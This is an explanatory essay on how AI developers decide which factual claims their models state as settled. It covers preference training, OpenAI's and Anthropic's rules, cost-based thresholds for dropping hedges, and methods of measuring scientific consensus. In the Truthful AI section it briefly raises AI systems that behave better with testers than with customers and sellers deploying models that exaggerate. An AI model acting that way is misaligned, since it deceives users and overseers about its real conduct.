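# Procedures for deciding which propositions an AI may treat as settled fact

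## What it means for an AI to treat a claim as settled

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer some factual questions with a plain yes or no, and others with a qualified answer or a survey of what different people think. A survey of opinions suggests to readers that the question is open, even when it is settled. Training strongly influences which questions get which kind of answer, so the companies that train the models need a way to decide which propositions deserve a plain yes or no.

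A model asked whether a daily glass of red wine is good for the heart might answer "No." It might answer "Probably not, though some older studies found a benefit." Or it might report that some researchers see a protective effect while others attribute the apparent benefit to the income and habits of moderate drinkers, and leave the reader to weigh the two views. These replies convey different amounts of doubt. None is a neutral fallback, because even presenting both views implies that both deserve consideration.

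Whether an AI treats a claim as settled may depend on an employee who writes a rule, or on a contractor who compares draft answers and prefers the more cautious one. Sometimes nobody chooses on purpose, and the developer lets the model reproduce whatever balance of opinion its training text contained.

A *claim* is a single statement that is true or false and precise enough to check. "One glass of wine a day lowers the risk of heart attack in adults over 50" is a claim, but "alcohol is bad" is too vague to be one. A *settled claim* is one that a developer trains a model to state as true, without hedging or presenting the opposing view as plausible. The term describes the model's behavior, so a settled claim can be false. A *certifier* is an institution or procedure whose verdict the developer accepts as grounds for treating a claim as settled, such as an academy of sciences or a program that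 checks mathematical proofs. The *threshold* is the degree of certainty or agreement a claim must reach to count as settled. A *training label* is any mark on a claim or answer that determines what the training process rewards.

### Where the decision enters a model

A model first learns from an enormous body of text by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers when the prediction is off. Nobody marks the sentences true or false at this stage. If nearly every text that mentions the boiling point of water gives the same figure, the model comes to assign that figure a high probability. Where writers disagree, it can continue a text on either side. The model learns roughly how people write about a claim, so a myth that people often repeat and rarely correct looks statistically much like a fact. Developers influence what the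 model learns through their choice of text, for example by dropping a website or including an encyclopedia several times.

Preference training follows. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater or another model picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a scoring function, which gives each answer a number *r*. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a two-point lead means about 88 percent. Training then shifts the model toward high-scoring answers. This can teach the model to hedge even if nobody writes a rule about it. If raters pick the cautious answer about red wine 88 times in 100, that answer scores about two points higher, and the model learns to be cautious about red wine.

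AI graders can disagree about what counts as a good answer to a contested question. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5 as judges of even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them said only that the issue was complex and that people differ, while Claude failed those pairs. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns testing models, not training them. Still, on pairs like these, a developer who used GPT-5 as the judge in preference training would reward vaguer answers than one who used Claude.

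Written rules of conduct also reach the model through training. Anthropic calls its main rulebook a constitution. *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced the current text, explains that Claude itself uses the document to generate training material, including data that teaches its contents, conversations where they might matter, responses that fit them, and rankings of possible responses. A model can therefore apply a single sentence about when to give several views to a great many cases and rank the possible answers in each.

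Training a model on one claim may also change how it treats others. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that training even a narrow behavior often has broad effects. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, which risks teaching the model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule to hedge on one disputed topic could plausibly lead the model to hedge on related plain facts too, though this is a guess, and their example concerns advice.

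A model that searches the web as it answers can state without hedging things it never learned in training, so what it treats as settled depends on the choice of source. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, contains an example. For a question about the population of Paraguay, OpenAI (2025) approves an answer that follows a web search and gives 6,972,807, from the website Worldometer's reworking of United Nations data. It rejects 6,109,644, the 2022 census figure, as probably out of date. But the approved number is 14 percent higher, far more than Paraguay could plausibly add in two or three years, so the figures must differ in method as well as date. OpenAI has in effect preferred an estimate to a count, and its only stated reason is the age of the count.

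### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about facts

OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. The edition of 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz found the new edition similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. That judgment covers the document as a whole, so individual sentences about factual questions may have been changed or removed.

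The October 2025 edition sorts questions by kind. For factual questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", OpenAI tells the model to rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally give context without taking a side, but it should plainly call genocide and slavery wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support." These two measures can conflict. If a third of a country accepts a claim with almost no evidence behind it, the instruction doesn't specify whether the claim should get a third of the answer or a passing mention.

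OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. In cases with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective," it wants the model to answer straightforwardly, without excessive qualification. For example, if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes without calling the question complex. That example is easy, and Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about many of the new examples in the 2026 edition, saying their answers are too overdetermined to teach much about difficult cases.

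In the flat-Earth example, the user takes for granted that the Earth is flat. The approved reply notes that some people believe this but that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. If the user shows interest, the model goes on to the evidence, such as ships whose hulls disappear over the horizon before their masts. If the user simply insists, the model repeats that the scientific consensus is otherwise and adds that it isn't there to persuade. The roundness of the Earth only just meets the definition of a settled claim here. The model doesn't treat a flat Earth as a live possibility, but it reports a consensus rather than stating that the Earth is round.

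For uncertainty in general, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't set a threshold for dropping the hedge, because OpenAI doesn't publish how much better each outcome is than the next. If dropping the hedge gains one point when the claim is true and loses nine when it is false, the flat answer scores better on average only when the claim is more than 90 percent likely to be true. At 90 percent, the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9). If the loss is only one point, the threshold is 50 percent. Applying the ranking also requires the scorer to already know which answer is right.

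Users can still ask an AI to treat a claim differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that users and developers can override, but only by explicit instruction, so that a change of factual stance stays visible. OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

In Anthropic's constitution, dated 21 January 2026, Askell and colleagues say they generally favor cultivating judgment over strict decision procedures, and their guidance on facts fits that preference. They want Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies." Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They also treat giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy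 or placate people as a breach of honesty, and call it "epistemic cowardice."

The same document calls for even-handedness on political and social topics. Claude should lean toward balanced information, generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself and stay factually accurate on sensitive subjects. It should try to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus." This implies that Claude may give one answer where there is an empirical consensus. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off the balanced treatment, for example to let users practice debating, but they cannot have Claude give users false information that could deceive them.

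These instructions apply to many ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations in the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while only about 0.01 percent included a question about whom or what to vote for. People more often asked about things like a candidate's position on an issue, where the model has to get facts right and has little occasion to take sides.

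### Who decides that a fact is clear

Both companies explain how a model should behave once the state of the evidence is known. OpenAI's passages on factual questions refer to "reliable sources" and "scientific support," and Anthropic's refer to evidence and consensus. In these passages, neither company names a certifier, lists settled claims, or gives a procedure for cases where informed people dispute whether a consensus exists. Either company's wording would allow any of the three forms of answer to the red-wine question.

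In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI itself certifies what the scientific consensus is on AI consciousness. For the question "Are you conscious?", it marks both a flat yes and a flat no as violations and approves an answer that expresses uncertainty. In a note, OpenAI calls this "a practical choice we made as the default behavior" and says it believes the answer reflects the current scientific consensus. The note cites no survey, report or scientific body. OpenAI also gives two reasons unrelated to the evidence: the answer is safer for people who are learning about AI, and researchers can easily remove it. The answer may well be right, but an outsider who wanted to contest it would have no record of how OpenAI measured the consensus or what finding would change the company's mind.

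OpenAI is more forthcoming about how it words its rules. It says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group from across its departments approves the final version. But a lawyer or product manager who is well placed to word a rule may have no standing to decide that a particular scientific question is closed. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't even address who is in charge of changes to its rules or who has to approve them.

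Critics with different sympathies have noted how much the constitution leaves to interpretation. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative US advocacy group, objects that Anthropic does little to explain how Claude identifies disinformation or judges a website's reliability. The group has a political stake, but its objection is fair. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* is more favorable. It praises the document's detail and contribution to transparency, but notes that many parts offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules.

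Anthropic has a reason for leaving this open. If Claude should follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree, binding it to their verdicts would defeat the purpose, and any fixed list of facts would go out of date. Askell and colleagues concede that relying on judgment sacrifices some predictability, transparency and ease of evaluation. For factual claims, that loss seems large. When a model departs from a health agency's position, a reader has no way to tell a well-founded dissent from an error, and the company has no written standard to check it against. Outside bodies may also set their own standards, as the US government has with its "truth-seeking" rules for the AI systems it buys.

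Testing doesn't supply the missing verdicts on which claims are true. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s on a measure of compliance with the Spec. But to score an answer, someone must first decide what a compliant answer is, and on a factual question that includes deciding what is true.

The two companies do not publish all their guidance. OpenAI says that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, and Anthropic says that it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, such as medical advice. Such material could include instructions to raters on factual questions, or even a register of settled claims, but neither company describes anything of the sort in its account of its rulebook. We also cannot infer from these two companies what Google, xAI or Meta tell their models. Outsiders cannot distinguish a developer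 that keeps a careful internal record of which facts it treats as settled, and why, from one that has never written any of this down.

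## Stating the claim and choosing how certain is certain enough

A developer keeping a record of settled claims would first have to word each entry precisely. "Climate change" can't be an entry, because people use the phrase for temperature measurements, an explanation of those measurements, forecasts and policies, and the evidence for some of these is much stronger than for others.

### Wording the claim

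*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world was on average 1.26 °C warmer from 2016 to 2025 than in 1850–1900, with a range of 1.13 to 1.36 °C. A model can state as fact that the world has warmed by more than 1 °C, because the whole range is above that figure, but it should present 1.26 °C as an estimate, because the true figure could easily differ by a few hundredths of a degree.

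Causes are harder to establish, because researchers have to separate human influence from natural variation, but here the evidence is overwhelming. The *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, describe it as "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The size of that influence is less certain. Forster and colleagues attribute 1.24 °C of the decade's warming to people, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C, more than twice as wide as the range for the total.

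Forecasts depend on a model of what happens next. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), Earth System Science Data's own summary of the research, projects that warming will pass 1.5 °C in about four years. Human-caused warming stood at 1.37 °C in 2025 and was growing by 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. The remaining 0.13 °C would take a little over three years at the fastest of those rates and six and a half at the slowest, so an AI shouldn't state the year as fact. It can state as fact what a source estimates, even when the true value is not settled. For example, NEI Magazine reports that the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is 3 °C.

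Policy judgments can't be settled this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of immediately phasing out fossil fuels, a proposition that combines facts with goals and values. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about it. A developer can separate out the factual parts, such as the finding that fossil fuels produced about 73 percent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, and leave the rest open. Some value judgments are harder to spot because they are part of a word or phrase's meaning. Calling a technology "dangerous" describes a risk and also expresses disapproval, and calling a risk "too much" assumes that somebody has decided how much is acceptable.

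A small change in scope can turn a settled claim into one that is open, unsupported or false. It is settled that human influence is the main cause of the warming since the late nineteenth century, because even 1.0 °C, the low end of the estimated range for human-caused warming, is well over half the total. Whether human influence is the main cause of last week's flood is open until someone studies that flood. The IPCC says that climate change affects many weather extremes in every region, which doesn't support a claim about all extremes. "People caused all of the warming" is also open, because the best estimate is close to all of it but the range allows for less, or for more if natural factors had a cooling effect. The IPCC describes the scale of recent changes as unprecedented over many centuries to many thousands of years, but "the Earth has never been this warm" is false, because it was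 much warmer in the age of the dinosaurs.

An ambiguous claim can be true on one reading and false on another. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for holding AI systems to standards of truthfulness, gives the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world," which is true of height but false of volume. It suggests scoring each reading for accuracy and weighting it by how likely a listener is to understand the sentence that way. If 80 percent of listeners think of height, the sentence scores about 0.8. For a register of settled claims, it would be simpler to write "tallest." The paper also suggests that one process decide what a statement means and another decide whether it is true, so that all the evaluators judge the same claim. For a developer, this would also prevent anyone from adjusting the wording afterwards to fit the verdict.

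### Setting the threshold

With the wording fixed, the developer has to decide how likely a claim must be before the model states it flatly. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the cost of stating it flatly when it is false, and *H* the cost of hedging when it is true. Assume for simplicity that flat truths and hedged falsehoods cost nothing. A flat statement then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and a hedge has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. The flat statement is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pH*, which rearranges to

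*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If a flat falsehood is 19 times as bad as a needless hedge, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. Only the ratio matters, so a developer doesn't need to measure either harm in dollars or lives.

*H* depends on how good the hedge is. When the claim is true, a vague survey of opinions misleads readers badly, while "almost certainly yes" hardly misleads them at all. If a developer replaces the survey with the better hedge, *H* might fall from 1 to 0.2. With *F* still at 19, the threshold would rise from 95 to about 99 percent, because a model that can express small doubts clearly has less reason to leave them out.

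The rule can also recommend absurd assertions if followed blindly. Suppose someone asks whether a wild mushroom is poisonous. A wrong yes would make them miss a dinner, but a hedge could lead to their death if the mushroom is poisonous. If the developer treats the second error as 99 times as bad as the first, the rule would have the model declare the mushroom poisonous whenever the probability is above 1 percent. Separating advice from assertion avoids this problem. The model can flatly say "Don't eat it" on a 1 percent chance and still be honest about the odds. For settled claims, then, high stakes are a reason to raise the threshold, but a developer also needs a minimum threshold that holds however the harms compare.

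A threshold that sounds strict can still let in many errors. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 settled claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, about 500 of them are false. At 99.9 percent, about 10 are false. A register that admits only claims above 95 percent should contain somewhat fewer than 500 false ones, because most entries will be well above the threshold, but only if the probabilities are accurate. Errors may also cluster, for instance when hundreds of claims rely on one flawed source.

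The larger number of claims calls for a higher threshold if the errors compound, for example if readers who catch the model stating a few dozen falsehoods as fact stop believing the 9,500 truths. If the harms simply add up, it doesn't, because 500 errors in 10,000 claims is the same rate as 5 in 100. A higher threshold also makes the model hedge on more true claims. Suppose 1,000 of the claims fall between 95 and 99.9 percent certainty, and 98 percent of those are true. Raising the threshold to 99.9 percent avoids 20 falsehoods but makes the model hedge on 980 truths, which is worthwhile only if a falsehood is more than 49 times as bad as a needless hedge.

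### Who decides what a mistake costs

The formula doesn't supply *F* and *H*, and philosophers have long argued over whether scientists can avoid choosing such numbers. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) assumes that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. (Courts similarly demand more proof to convict someone than to make them pay a debt.) Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgments as scientists, and not only as citizens. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive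 risk*.

Conventional cutoffs don't remove the judgment. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook which says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5 percent. He explains that level as being wrong one time in twenty, which is a little loose. The level limits how often a test raises a false alarm when there is no effect, not the share of positive results that are wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and detect 80 of the true ones. They will also get about 45 false alarms from the other 900, so 36 percent of their positive results are wrong. A developer therefore can't enter *p* = 0.95 just because a result is significant at the 5 percent level. A survey in which 95 percent of experts agree doesn't by itself justify that number either.

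Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, reverses Rudner's argument. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis that the batch is safe would suit both. Jeffrey infers that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let the doctor and the vet weigh the consequences of a mistake themselves.

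Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He says that reporting a probability of 0.97 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counts the objection among the strongest against his view and concedes that the difficulties he faces may be fatal to it. He also admits that his picture looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks present Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as laws, without a probability attached.

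Douglas (2000) raises a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that values enter before anyone has a probability to report. Her main case is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of rats exposed to dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists have classified the same slides of rat livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumors each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled cases by majority vote, and a published account described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review. Classifying borderline cases as harmless risks too little regulation, and classifying them as cancerous risks too much. A probability computed from any of these counts would already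 reflect somebody's view of which mistake was worse.

This example seems to deserve more weight than the abstract dispute, because a developer makes the same kind of choice when it decides which studies and experts to count.

### Can a developer leave the choice to users?

An AI developer has one advantage over Jeffrey's scientist, because a chatbot can ask what the vaccine is for, whereas the doctor and the vet read the same laboratory report. Jeffrey allows that a scientist could make a separate decision for each use. But a model that does this is weighing the consequences of error on the user's behalf, which Jeffrey wanted users to do themselves.

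Users could also set the threshold themselves. Many training methods reward right answers, penalize wrong ones and let the model abstain, but they fix how much risk of error the model accepts. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to answer or abstain according to a confidence level given in the prompt. In principle, a doctor could ask for 99 percent confidence and a quiz player for 50 percent. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues had failed to produce different behavior at different confidence levels.

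Most people will never set a number, though, so the developer still has to choose a default. A model would also be tiresome to read if it attached a probability to every statement about the boiling point of water. Jeffrey's solution requires accurate probabilities, and the training that makes a model pleasant to use can make them less accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well.

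Jeffrey's reply therefore helps with forecasts and disputed medical questions, where a number is informative and people's stakes differ, but it can't justify the default for everything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi defended value-free science differently, arguing that individual scientists needn't weigh the consequences of error because their profession has already fixed the standards of inference. A developer could likewise publish one threshold for all its raters. The threshold would still reflect a value judgment, but outsiders could see it and dispute it.

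### The *Truthful AI* proposal

Evans and colleagues propose regulating AI systems for truthfulness, which means saying only what is true, rather than honesty, which means saying only what the system believes. They prefer truthfulness because outsiders could check and enforce it without looking inside the system, and because an honesty rule could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

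Since no evaluator knows everything that is true, evaluators look for "negligent suspected-falsehoods." A statement is a *suspected falsehood* if it is unacceptably likely to be false, given everything the evaluators know. It is *negligent* if the AI system could feasibly have recognized this when it made the statement. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood depends on the subject and on how confidently the statement is worded, so an unhedged statement can be a suspected falsehood even if it is more than 50 percent likely to be true.

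To test for negligence, evaluators could put other AI systems in the same situation. Suppose a sales model says a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type. The statement was negligent if nearly all comparable models would have given a more accurate answer or said they didn't know. The comparison is with current AI in general, because judging each system by its own abilities would reward companies for deploying weak ones. This test works badly when one system dominates a market, or when all sellers have the same incentive to deploy models that exaggerate.

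Enforcement could come before or after release. *Certification* here means approving a whole AI system before release. The certifying body needs full access to the system and a guarantee that the company releases the same version. To measure a rate of one negligent falsehood per 1,000 inputs, it must test thousands of inputs at the very least. A system might also behave better with testers than with customers. *Adjudication* means judging particular statements after someone challenges them. It deals with real conversations, but it requires records of what the model said and in what context, and the power to punish violations. Evans and colleagues see a case for combining the two.

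The standard is much better at catching overconfidence than excessive caution, so a model that hedged on everything could pass. It would let a model say almost anything with suitable caveats, even that the Earth seems flat to it, provided the model adds that almost every scientist disagrees. In the formula, the standard penalizes *F* but leaves *H* to the market, where the hope is that annoyed users will choose models with fewer caveats. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes does penalize excessive hedging, because it puts a hedged right answer below a confident one.

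Evans and colleagues worry most about who would control the evaluating body, citing Orwell's Ministry of Truth. A political faction might appoint sympathetic judges. These judges' verdicts would then become precedents, or training data for the AI systems that help with later cases, and the bias would outlast the people who introduced it. Evans and colleagues want verdicts to rest on evidence rather than precedent, and they treat any ban on opinions stated with proper caveats as a warning sign. They also suggest having several evaluating bodies. This would make it harder for one group to control all of them, but they admit it would also make it easier to capture at least one.

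Some later proposals address the threshold rather than institutions. Kalai and colleagues want the standard tests of AI models to state a confidence target *t* in their instructions, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. This is the same rule as before, with *H* = 1 and *F* equal to the penalty. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know," which makes guessing the best policy however unsure the model is. They say the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but harm varies too much between problems, applications and users for this to be practical, so they would accept a somewhat arbitrary target as long as the test states it openly. Their scoring also requires an answer key, which someone still has to write when a factual claim is disputed.

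## Testing a claim against scientific consensus and mathematical proof

For most claims about nature, the scientists who study the subject are the best judges of what is settled. A developer can find out what they think by counting their papers for and against the claim, reading their institutions' reports, or polling them. Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a computer can check every step of a proof.

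### Counting papers

To count papers, researchers choose search terms, collect the matching papers, sort them by position, and calculate what share supports the claim. John Cook and colleagues did this for climate change in 2013. Their search for "global warming" and "global climate change" found 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011, and volunteers rated the abstracts. About 32.6 percent endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7 percent rejected it, 0.3 percent expressed uncertainty and 66.4 percent took no position. Leaving out the papers with no position gives 32.6 / (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3), or 97 percent. Skeptical Science's *Our new research is published* (2026) describes this as 97 percent of "relevant climate papers," a phrase that obscures the removal of two-thirds of the sample.

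Critics objected to that removal. Some of them kept all 11,944 papers in the total, counted only abstracts that explicitly blamed people for most of the warming, and got a figure below 1 percent. This is a poor measure of opinion, because scientists seldom use an abstract to endorse what their readers already accept. Few biology papers, for example, state that evolution happened. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Only about one in seven replied. Among the papers they rated, the share with no position fell to roughly a third, and 97 percent of the rest endorsed human-caused warming.

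The critics were right that many of the endorsing abstracts only implied that people contribute to warming, without saying how much. The count is therefore good evidence that scientists think people are warming the planet, but weaker evidence that they think people caused most of the warming. To support the stronger claim, a developer needs the studies that separate human influence from natural variation.

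Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry repeated the exercise in 2021 with newer papers. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were skeptical of human-caused warming. A search of the full set for phrases typical of skeptical papers found 28. They put the consensus above 99 percent, counting papers with no position in the total. Cook's rule of excluding those papers would barely change the result, because roughly 900 papers in the sample endorsed human-caused warming, and the four skeptical papers would still be less than half a percent of those that took a position.

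### Reading a formal report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks the authors. The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments, and they must respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments. Government delegates must then reach consensus on each sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, and the authors can block wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

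One determined government can hold up a sentence it dislikes, so this procedure is better at keeping false statements out of the summary than at including true ones. If a finding is missing from the summary, a developer should check the chapters before concluding that scientists dispute it.

IPCC reports use fixed terms for probabilities. "Virtually certain" means 99 to 100 percent, "extremely likely" 95 to 100, "very likely" 90 to 100 and "likely" 66 to 100. If a developer sets its threshold at 95 percent, "extremely likely" findings pass and "very likely" ones may not. At 99 percent, only "virtually certain" findings pass. The reports also rate confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. These ratings have no numerical values, so a developer can't compare them directly with a threshold.

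IPCC authors can omit the uncertainty qualifier when they consider something an established fact, but the IPCC has no rule for deciding when to do so. A developer makes the same decision when telling a model to stop hedging. Vickers (2023), in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, quotes an IPCC author who asked where the boundary lies between "established fact" and "very high confidence." He writes that in practice the authors rely on a shared intuition.

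Medical researchers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence about each effect of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, starts at low. Raters lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs that researchers left unfavorable results unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

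GRADE initially rates the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer as low because it comes from observational studies rather than randomized trials. The rating can rise to high because the effect is enormous and heavier smokers get more cancer. The evidence that a daily glass of red wine protects the heart is also mostly observational, but the apparent benefit is modest and the drinkers' income and habits could explain it. A developer who relied on GRADE would have the model state plainly that smoking causes lung cancer but hedge about the benefits of wine. The ratings aren't probabilities, though, and a low rating means that the evidence is weak, not that the claim is false.

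The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine answer questions by committee. Staff write a statement of the task, screen candidates for conflicts of interest, and publish the proposed membership for comment. The committee gathers evidence largely in public and deliberates in private. Anonymous reviewers then criticize the draft, and the committee has to answer them before the report comes out. The study's sponsor can't edit the conclusions. Members can publish a dissent, but they rarely do.

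That rarity is hard to interpret. The philosopher John Beatty has described a US panel of the 1950s that had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. Its geneticists disagreed, but they presented a common position because they worried that they would lose their authority if they showed it. Miriam Solomon studied the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health held for decades, and found that they usually took place after most specialists had made up their minds. The conferences therefore did more to publicize agreement than to produce it. She also warns that deliberation can lead to groupthink. Jacob Stegenga argues that such conferences can easily take in all the evidence and judge it by many criteria, but find it harder to get different experts to agree on one assessment. Two panels with the same evidence might therefore reach different verdicts.

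A unanimous report shows what a group was willing to sign. To learn what its members believed, a developer would need their individual estimates, preferably collected before the discussion started.

### Vickers's 95 percent criterion

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a rule for recognizing "future-proof" claims, which science will never overturn. At least 95 percent of the relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim without caveats and to call it an established scientific fact. Their community must also be large, international and diverse in its perspectives. Vickers asserts that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned.

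Under this rule, a model would state without qualification what nearly all scientists state without qualification. This suits a developer well because nobody at the company would have to judge the underlying evidence, which Vickers thinks is too vast for any individual to assess. His examples are narrow: smoking causes cancer, and human beings evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. Scientists could learn much more about how smoking causes cancer without overturning the claim that it does.

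The historical record is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody polled scientists at the time, and historians have to estimate past agreement when they already know which claims failed. Nineteenth-century physics looks like a counterexample, since physicists overwhelmingly accepted classical theories that turned out to be wrong. Vickers replies that their community wasn't diverse enough to count. It was at least 99 percent male and consisted of a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He adds that he can set a high standard, because he only needs the claims that meet it to be safe. This is logically correct, but if he can disqualify a community after its consensus fails, critics can't test the rule against history.

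The philosopher David Harker raised a related worry that the geologists who rejected continental drift might easily have been more diverse and still wrong. Vickers doubts that a more diverse community would have reached 95 percent agreement on a false claim. He suggests that nineteenth-century physicists would have been more cautious if more of them had been women, and cites two papers on gender and overconfidence. One of them is about stock market investors, which is weak support for a claim about physicists.

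Even a perfect record would leave room for error. Suppose *n* independent claims met the criterion and none failed. If the true failure rate were *r*, the chance of this would be (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*. Vickers lists 30 specific facts. Even if none of 30 claims failed, the failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 claims without a failure. Vickers presents his 30 only as examples, and there must be many more such facts, but nobody has counted them. The facts also aren't independent, and scientists have had little time to overturn the recent ones.

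Inmaculada de Melo-Martín accused Vickers of arguing in a circle, because we need a sufficiently diverse community to identify a future-proof claim, but we learn how much diversity is sufficient from communities that produced future-proof claims. Vickers answers that we can confirm some claims independently. GPS satellites, for example, let us watch the continents move, so we can see what sort of community got that question right. This breaks the circle, but only by using claims that instruments can confirm directly, and those are the claims for which a developer least needs a poll.

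All three reviewers in that exchange asked how anyone would know that agreement had passed 95 percent. Vickers suggests looking for debate at the relevant conferences, and he wants a permanent institute to poll scientists. The answer will depend on who counts as a relevant expert. A poll on climate change would find very high agreement among IPCC authors and less among everyone with an engineering degree.

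### When agreement is evidence of truth

Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, argues that a good track record isn't enough, because it could be accidental. Someone must also explain what truth-related reasons could lead 95 percent of scientists to agree, and why fashion or career pressure couldn't produce the same agreement. Vickers's explanation is that science rewards criticism, so if there were room for doubt, well over 5 percent of scientists would have expressed some. But he grants that scientists may also adopt a view because it is popular, and Alai reports that Vickers ultimately relies on the track record.

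Alai's own answer is that scientists may agree because a theory has made risky predictions that came true. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within 1° of where calculations from Newton's theory of gravity had placed it. A guess would be that close about 2 times in 360, or 1 in 180. Alai infers that the parts of Newton's theory essential to the prediction had a 179 in 180 chance of being true. This doesn't follow, for the same reason that a 5 percent significance level doesn't make a result 95 percent likely to be true. Alai defends the inference by arguing that scientists don't choose theories at random, but he doesn't take the figures literally and allows that success may show only that a theory is partly true. Newton's theory is an example, since Einstein's replaced it but the planet it predicted exists. "An unseen planet is disturbing the orbit of Uranus" would therefore have been a better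 entry in a register than "Newton's law is exactly right."

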